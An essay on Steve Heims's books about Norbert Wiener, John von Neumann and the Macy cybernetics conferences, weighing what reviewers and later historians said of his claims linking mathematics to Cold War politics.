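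No theorem determines which set of scores the strategists should use. They have to judge what their country wants and what the other side is like, and their temperament and politics can affect that judgement. This is close to Oppenheimer's point. But to apply it to von Neumann, Heims would need evidence that von Neumann saw the Soviet Union this way and that his habits of mind were the reason. Peierls asked for no more than this when he wrote that a conclusion must be argued and, if it can't be proved, at least made plausible. McCarthy likewise complained that Heims often assumed what the book was supposed to prove.

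### Von Neumann's logic and his politics

Heims suggests that von Neumann's attraction to bureaucratic power and his ideological rigidity are connected to his drive for certainty through axioms, the few stated assumptions from which a whole subject is derived. This is Heims's boldest connection, and the one Andersen picks out.

Some well-known cases count against this. Von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union early, and American Heritage's *prisoners dilemma* quotes him as saying, "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" But generals and members of Congress were making the same arguments, and few of them can have reached their position through axioms. Bertrand Russell, who had tried to derive mathematics from logic, wrote just after Hiroshima that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but he later became famous as a peace campaigner.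 Wiener had taken his doctorate in mathematical logic, yet he opposed military work after the war, so a taste for logic evidently went with very different politics.

Heims could fairly answer that the book describes von Neumann's particular combination of traits and offers no general law about logicians, but then the argument depends entirely on the details of von Neumann's life. Later writers have kept the more modest part of the idea. In The Nation's *The World John von Neumann Built*, the physicist Freeman Dyson says that von Neumann had a special gift for turning problems in all areas of mathematics into problems of logic, and the essay extends this to nearly everything that interested him. This supports Heims on von Neumann's style of thought but leaves open whether that style shaped his politics.

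Historians have also kept looking for the links that Peierls found elusive. Robert Leonard's *New Light on von Neumann* (2009) brings politics and psychology into the history of game theory's origins. Leonard's sources include von Neumann's papers and his correspondence in Hungarian with Rudolf Ortvay, a physicist in Budapest. Such letters can show what von Neumann was worrying about while he worked on a problem, which is far better evidence of a link than a resemblance between his mathematics and his politics.

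## The MIT Press books and what reviewers said of them

Heims planned a book about the Macy conferences before writing the one about von Neumann and Wiener. In the preface to *The Cybernetics Group*, Heims describes in the first person how this plan came about and the turn away from physics. As a physicist during the Vietnam War, Heims "felt a need to gain a broader perspective" on how scientists worked and where science had gone since 1945. Heims began finding out what people in anthropology, biology, psychology and mathematics departments were doing, and around then came across the published proceedings of the Macy conferences. People from so many of these fields had attended that a history of the meetings looked like a good way to study the fields together.

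Heims found the Macy group too large for a first book, so he wrote about two of the participants and returned to the others when that book was finished. This explains why his articles on the group came out in 1975 and 1977, before the double biography. He doesn't say in the preface how his job at Wayne State ended.

### Wiener's refusal and von Neumann's weapons work

In the 1980 book, Heims asks why two mathematicians who shared so many interests took opposite sides over nuclear weapons. According to Andersen, he looks for the answer in their upbringing, mathematical inclinations and moral imagination.

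In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter in which Wiener refused to send a copy of a wartime paper to a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company. Heims reprinted the letter in the 1989 edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Wiener wrote that scientists customarily give information to anyone who seriously asks for it, but that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so was not necessarily innocent. He argued that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home, so a scientist who wanted no part in this had to take responsibility for whom he told. He did not expect to publish anything more "which may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

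He admitted that his refusal would not stop anyone, since the government owned the paper and the company could get it by other means. A supporter of deterrence would dispute his claim about missiles and say that they protect civilians by making an enemy afraid to attack. Von Neumann, who wanted the United States to be militarily strong, became a leading adviser to the Air Force and in 1955 joined the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme.

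Heims's 1989 introduction to the book contrasts Wiener with his mentor, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. Hardy wrote in 1940 that real mathematics had no effect on war, and gave number theory and relativity as examples. Heims points out that physicists were by then experimenting with turning matter into energy, with a bomb in mind. Wiener called Hardy's attitude "pure escapism" and noted that electrical engineers used number theory. If Wiener was right, mathematicians can't escape responsibility for how their work is used by avoiding applications, which probably helps to explain why Heims looked for politics in the mathematics itself.

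### Chance, certainty and politics

In *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017), the journalist Doug Hill uses the double biography to trace how chance connected mathematics and politics for Wiener. As a young man, Wiener published an attack on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to derive mathematics from logic. He thought it highly probable that "we can get no certainty that is absolute" in this way. Later, looking at the Charles River from his office at MIT, he wondered how to find a pattern in ripples that seemed random. He adopted the American physicist Willard Gibbs's approach, which was to consider many possible worlds at once and give each a probability, because nobody knows the present state of the world exactly.

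The physicist Freeman Dyson explains in *Norbert Wiener*, in The New York Review of Books, that Wiener, with his "Wiener measure", gave mathematicians their first rigorous way to discuss the collective behaviour of wiggly curves. During the war, Wiener used it to predict the course of an aircraft whose pilot was swerving to avoid being hit.

A much simpler version shows what kind of answer his method gives. Let x₀ be the aircraft's present distance from its average course, and xₙ its distance n seconds later. Suppose these distances average zero, have variance σ², and have a correlation of ρⁿ with each other. The gunner predicts that xₙ will be c times x₀ and wants the c with the smallest average squared error. That error is

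average of (xₙ − cx₀)² = σ²(1 − 2cρⁿ + c²).

The error is smallest when c = ρⁿ, where it equals σ²(1 − ρ²ⁿ). If ρ is 0.8, the typical miss is 60% of σ one second ahead and 94% five seconds ahead. At five seconds, the prediction is hardly better than aiming at the average course. Better mathematics can't remove this error, because no one can tell from the aircraft's present position what the pilot will do next.

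Someone who thinks about aircraft like this may well distrust any plan that relies on controlling a technology after its release. Hill makes this connection, and sees Wiener's feeling for uncertainty as the basis of his ethical stands. In Andersen's summary, Heims contrasts Wiener with von Neumann and his lifelong effort to deny legitimacy to contingency and change, "the stuff of politics and ethics".

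This is hard to reconcile with von Neumann's mathematics, which makes heavy use of chance. In his theory of games, the safest way to play is often to choose at random, and his work on automata included building reliable computers from unreliable parts. He wasn't rigid about axioms either. He had worked on David Hilbert's programme to prove mathematics consistent, and when Kurt Gödel showed around 1930 that the programme could not succeed, von Neumann accepted the result almost at once and moved on.

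A narrower contrast holds up. Wiener's method gives a best guess and its likely error, whereas von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a result a player can guarantee against the worst possible opponent. That guarantee might appeal more to someone preparing for a hostile Soviet Union. But Wiener developed his theory of prediction while working on anti-aircraft guns, so the mathematics clearly didn't determine how it was used.

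Heims had better evidence for how other scientists saw Wiener. For several years, he asked mathematicians and scientists what they thought of Wiener's social concerns. As Hill quotes Heims, the typical answer began, "Wiener was a great mathematician, but he was also an eccentric". They found him hard to take seriously on society because it was outside his expertise. Heims was summarising many conversations, so the wording can't be checked against a named witness. The objection would apply equally to von Neumann, who had no more training in politics than Wiener and far more influence on policy.

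### *The Cybernetics Group*

The 1991 book follows the psychologists, anthropologists, sociologists and psychiatrists, and mostly leaves aside the engineers, biologists and mathematicians. Heims contacted as many participants as possible and, according to the publisher, met and talked with many of them. Most had died by the time Heims wrote the preface. These conversations matter because the first five of the ten conferences, by all accounts the liveliest, had no published proceedings, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*. Memories several decades old are poor evidence of who said what, but there may be little other evidence for those five meetings besides letters and notes.

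*A Cybernetic Musing All the 8s* (2023), an essay on the website of the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville, tells how McCulloch brought in Heinz von Foerster, who was visiting the United States to promote a quantum theory of memory. Mead insisted that von Foerster become the group's secretary and edit its proceedings, to improve what he called his "execrable English". Von Foerster then proposed that the group adopt Wiener's word "cybernetics" as its name. During the Vietnam War, Heims came across the later proceedings, which von Foerster had edited.

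For the book's first draft, Heims read the participants' publications as contributions to progress in their own fields. But much of the social science was unconvincing as science, and some of it had "only a thin scientific veneer". The draft was not coherent, and Heims put it aside for a few years.

Heims returned to the book with a different question that came from changing attitudes among historians and sociologists of science. In the new draft he looked at elite groups, whose shared assumptions about what is valid and valuable set a field's priorities, including who gets money and what gets published. He made conversations between researchers the main thread because they show these assumptions at work.

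This approach can explain how weak work came to be accepted, but only if the historian is right that it was weak. Heims had never practised any of these social sciences. In the preface, Heims warns readers of this, mentions consulting specialists, and admits that an outsider will gloss over technical points. Heims also argues that outsiders have an advantage because they don't share a discipline's premises, and compares the position to that of Alexis de Tocqueville writing about America.

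The publisher's text, which dusan (2017) reproduces in *Steve Joshua Heims* on the Monoskop archive, describes the spirit of the times as "postwar confidence and cold-war paranoia". Heims is more specific in his 1989 introduction, where he says that American social scientists tried harder than ever after the war to be seen as scientific and readily borrowed the engineers' language. Continental European thinkers, he says, paid more attention to the human subject and made smaller claims for their expertise. The comparison supports Heims's case, because Europeans would probably have taken up cybernetics just as readily if it had spread purely on its merits. But European and American social thought had differed long before 1945, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the Cold War.

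### The introductions to Wiener's books

In the same introduction, Heims gives a small example of political pressure on a text. Wiener had called the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) a protest against the inhuman use of human beings. That edition ended by comparing American anti-communism with the methods of the Communist Party and the Catholic Church. Most of this criticism of America is absent from the 1954 second edition, which is more philosophical and less political. Heims missed the bluntness of the original and printed its closing pages as an appendix.

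Heims connects the change with the 1954 hearings at which Oppenheimer, who had urged delay on the hydrogen bomb, was labelled a security risk. Heims writes that it is not surprising that a publisher would prefer a different focus in that atmosphere. This is plausible, but he cites no letter or editor's note showing that the publisher asked for the cuts. He also says that Wiener was busy with other projects, took little interest in the revision and must have agreed to it. Von Neumann's position in these years is also hard to categorize, since he testified for Oppenheimer although the two disagreed about the hydrogen bomb.

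Heims's main point about computers is that the technical part of cybernetics can be separated from Wiener's humane philosophy and then serve a mechanical or even militaristic outlook. Heims wants people to ask who benefits from a machine before asking what it can do. One example is David Noble's history of automation in the machine-tool industry, which describes how machinists' skills were made unnecessary. For Heims, the worst case is war, particularly the Reagan government's spending on systems for commanding a long nuclear war.

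Heims also criticizes cognitive science, which treats thinking as information processing. In the introduction, Heims traces the field's origins partly to the postwar discussions of cybernetics and says that it "entirely ignores" culture, history and feelings, and so has an impoverished model of a human being. "Entirely" is too strong, and Heims gives no example of a theory that fails for this reason.

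Heims calls Wiener's comments on technology "on the whole prophetic". But according to McCarthy's review of the double biography, Wiener expected automatic factories to replace most manual labour before 1970. Stephan, reviewing Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), writes that such factories did arrive, but more slowly than Wiener expected and without the great bursts of unemployment he feared.

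Heims's other introduction is to *Invention*, which Wiener had abandoned at the editing stage, returning his advance.

### What the reviewers made of the double biography

McCarthy (1980) is a draft review of the double biography and Morris Kline's *Mathematics: The Loss of Certainty*, dated 24 October 1980. A typeset version, McCarthy (1984), has a later file date but the same text. Neither names a journal, and no published version is known.

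McCarthy thinks the book's thesis is simply that Wiener was moral and von Neumann immoral in their attitudes to the uses of science. He objects to its "loaded adjectives" and says Heims makes claims without argument, for example that Truman decided to use the atomic bomb solely to intimidate the Soviet Union, and that Eisenhower's atoms-for-peace proposals were a "benign veneer". McCarthy also notes that the photographs end with two of deformed Japanese babies. If he reports the passage on Truman correctly, it is a serious fault in the book. Historians argue about how much the Soviet Union mattered to that decision, but Truman was also trying to end a war.

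Andersen came to almost the opposite conclusion about bias, finding that Heims regarded both men without scientific reverence or political disdain. His sympathies were probably closer to Heims's than McCarthy's were. He was a former editor at the Hastings Center, an ethics institute, and his review contrasted Wiener's "humanist critique" with von Neumann's "cavalier incitement". His praise for the book's fairness therefore counts for less than his criticisms. He found the prose pedestrian and the moral tone cloying, and complained that Heims too often stressed the obvious. He also thought that Heims had neglected to use each life to illuminate the other, and that Wiener and von Neumann were alike in many ways. He found the result "inert" but important, and still highly recommended it as the starting point for any serious work on the subject.

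In a 1981 review for *Technology Review*, which he later quoted in his *New York Review* essay, Dyson made a similar complaint about how Heims tells the story. He wrote that Heims stands "at the front of the stage" and makes it hard to hear the characters. If Heims had let them speak for themselves, Dyson thought, the book would have contributed to understanding "the great moral dilemma of our age". McCarthy, Andersen and Dyson disagree about much else, so their shared irritation with Heims's commentary is probably justified. Peierls's complaint in *The New York Review of Books* that Heims's scrutiny was biased also lends some support to their criticism.

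McCarthy also criticized Heims for not trying to assess the later influence of Wiener's or von Neumann's work. McCarthy thought that neither man's approach had done as well as Turing's. That seemed a strong point in 1980, but it seems weaker now because the leading AI systems are neural networks, which descend from the model of nerve cells that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943. These systems run on programmed digital computers, as Turing proposed, but they learn most of their abilities from data instead of having programmers write out each mental process.

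Stone (1983), a mathematician of von Neumann's generation, reviewed the book over five pages in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. He refers readers to Stanislaw Ulam and Herman Goldstine, who had worked with von Neumann, and to Pesi Masani, who had worked with Wiener.

In 1992, the physicist R. V. Jones reviewed *The Cybernetics Group* in *New Scientist*, and the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles reviewed it in *History of the Human Sciences*. Hayles later wrote at length about the Macy conferences in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), which examines how people came to think of information as separate from bodies. Heims had raised a related worry in 1989, complaining that the cybernetic picture of the mind belittled the experience of being alive.

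### Later biographies and histories

Masani's biography of Wiener came out in 1990, and Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman's *Dark Hero of the Information Age* followed in 2005. Dyson compares both with Heims's book in his New York Review essay. He considers Masani's the best scholarship and the only one to show Wiener as a working mathematician. Conway and Siegelman cite Heims often but don't accept all his judgements. They describe a friendship between Wiener and von Neumann based on common interests and deep respect. When von Neumann began building a computer at Princeton in 1946, for example, Wiener recommended his own collaborator Julian Bigelow, who became its chief engineer.

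Dyson thinks Heims strayed far from the truth by reducing this relationship to a struggle between black and white, with the two men as polar opposites. Dyson's main evidence is a long, friendly letter about the brain that von Neumann wrote to Wiener in November 1946, which Masani prints in full. In the letter, von Neumann says he feels "an intense need" to discuss the subject with Wiener.

The letter shows that Wiener and von Neumann were not opposites as scientists. It is much weaker evidence about the political contrast Heims drew between them, because it was written two months before Wiener's refusal appeared in the *Atlantic Monthly* and more than three years before Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. Dyson himself says that their paths diverged after the war, when von Neumann accepted government money for his research and Wiener refused it.

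Conway and Siegelman also had sources that Heims lacked in 1980. Wiener's daughters gave them access to his private papers, and the death of his widow in 1989 had removed the main obstacle to telling the family's story. In 1951 Wiener suddenly broke with McCulloch and his young colleagues, which ended a promising collaboration on the brain. Conway and Siegelman say he did so because he believed a false accusation about the colleagues' conduct towards one of his daughters. Dyson is cautious about this because the story of how Wiener heard the accusation depends on one informant, who told it ten years later. If their account is true, a history built on the Cold War or on elite groups would miss the cause of one of the most important breaks in the history of cybernetics.

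Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* gives Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as large a part as Wiener. Stephan says that the book took Kline most of fifteen years and draws heavily on archives and professional journals. The book supports Heims's view that funding guided research. Kline traces the links between researchers, foundation officers and government figures, and reports that grant proposals that mentioned cybernetics did well in the 1950s. He also shows that Wiener disparaged how social scientists applied his ideas, and so shared some of Heims's doubts about their work.

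Heims's reputation among cyberneticians rests more on the second book. *A Cybernetic Musing All the 8s* credits it with drawing attention back to the Macy meetings as an equal source of the field.
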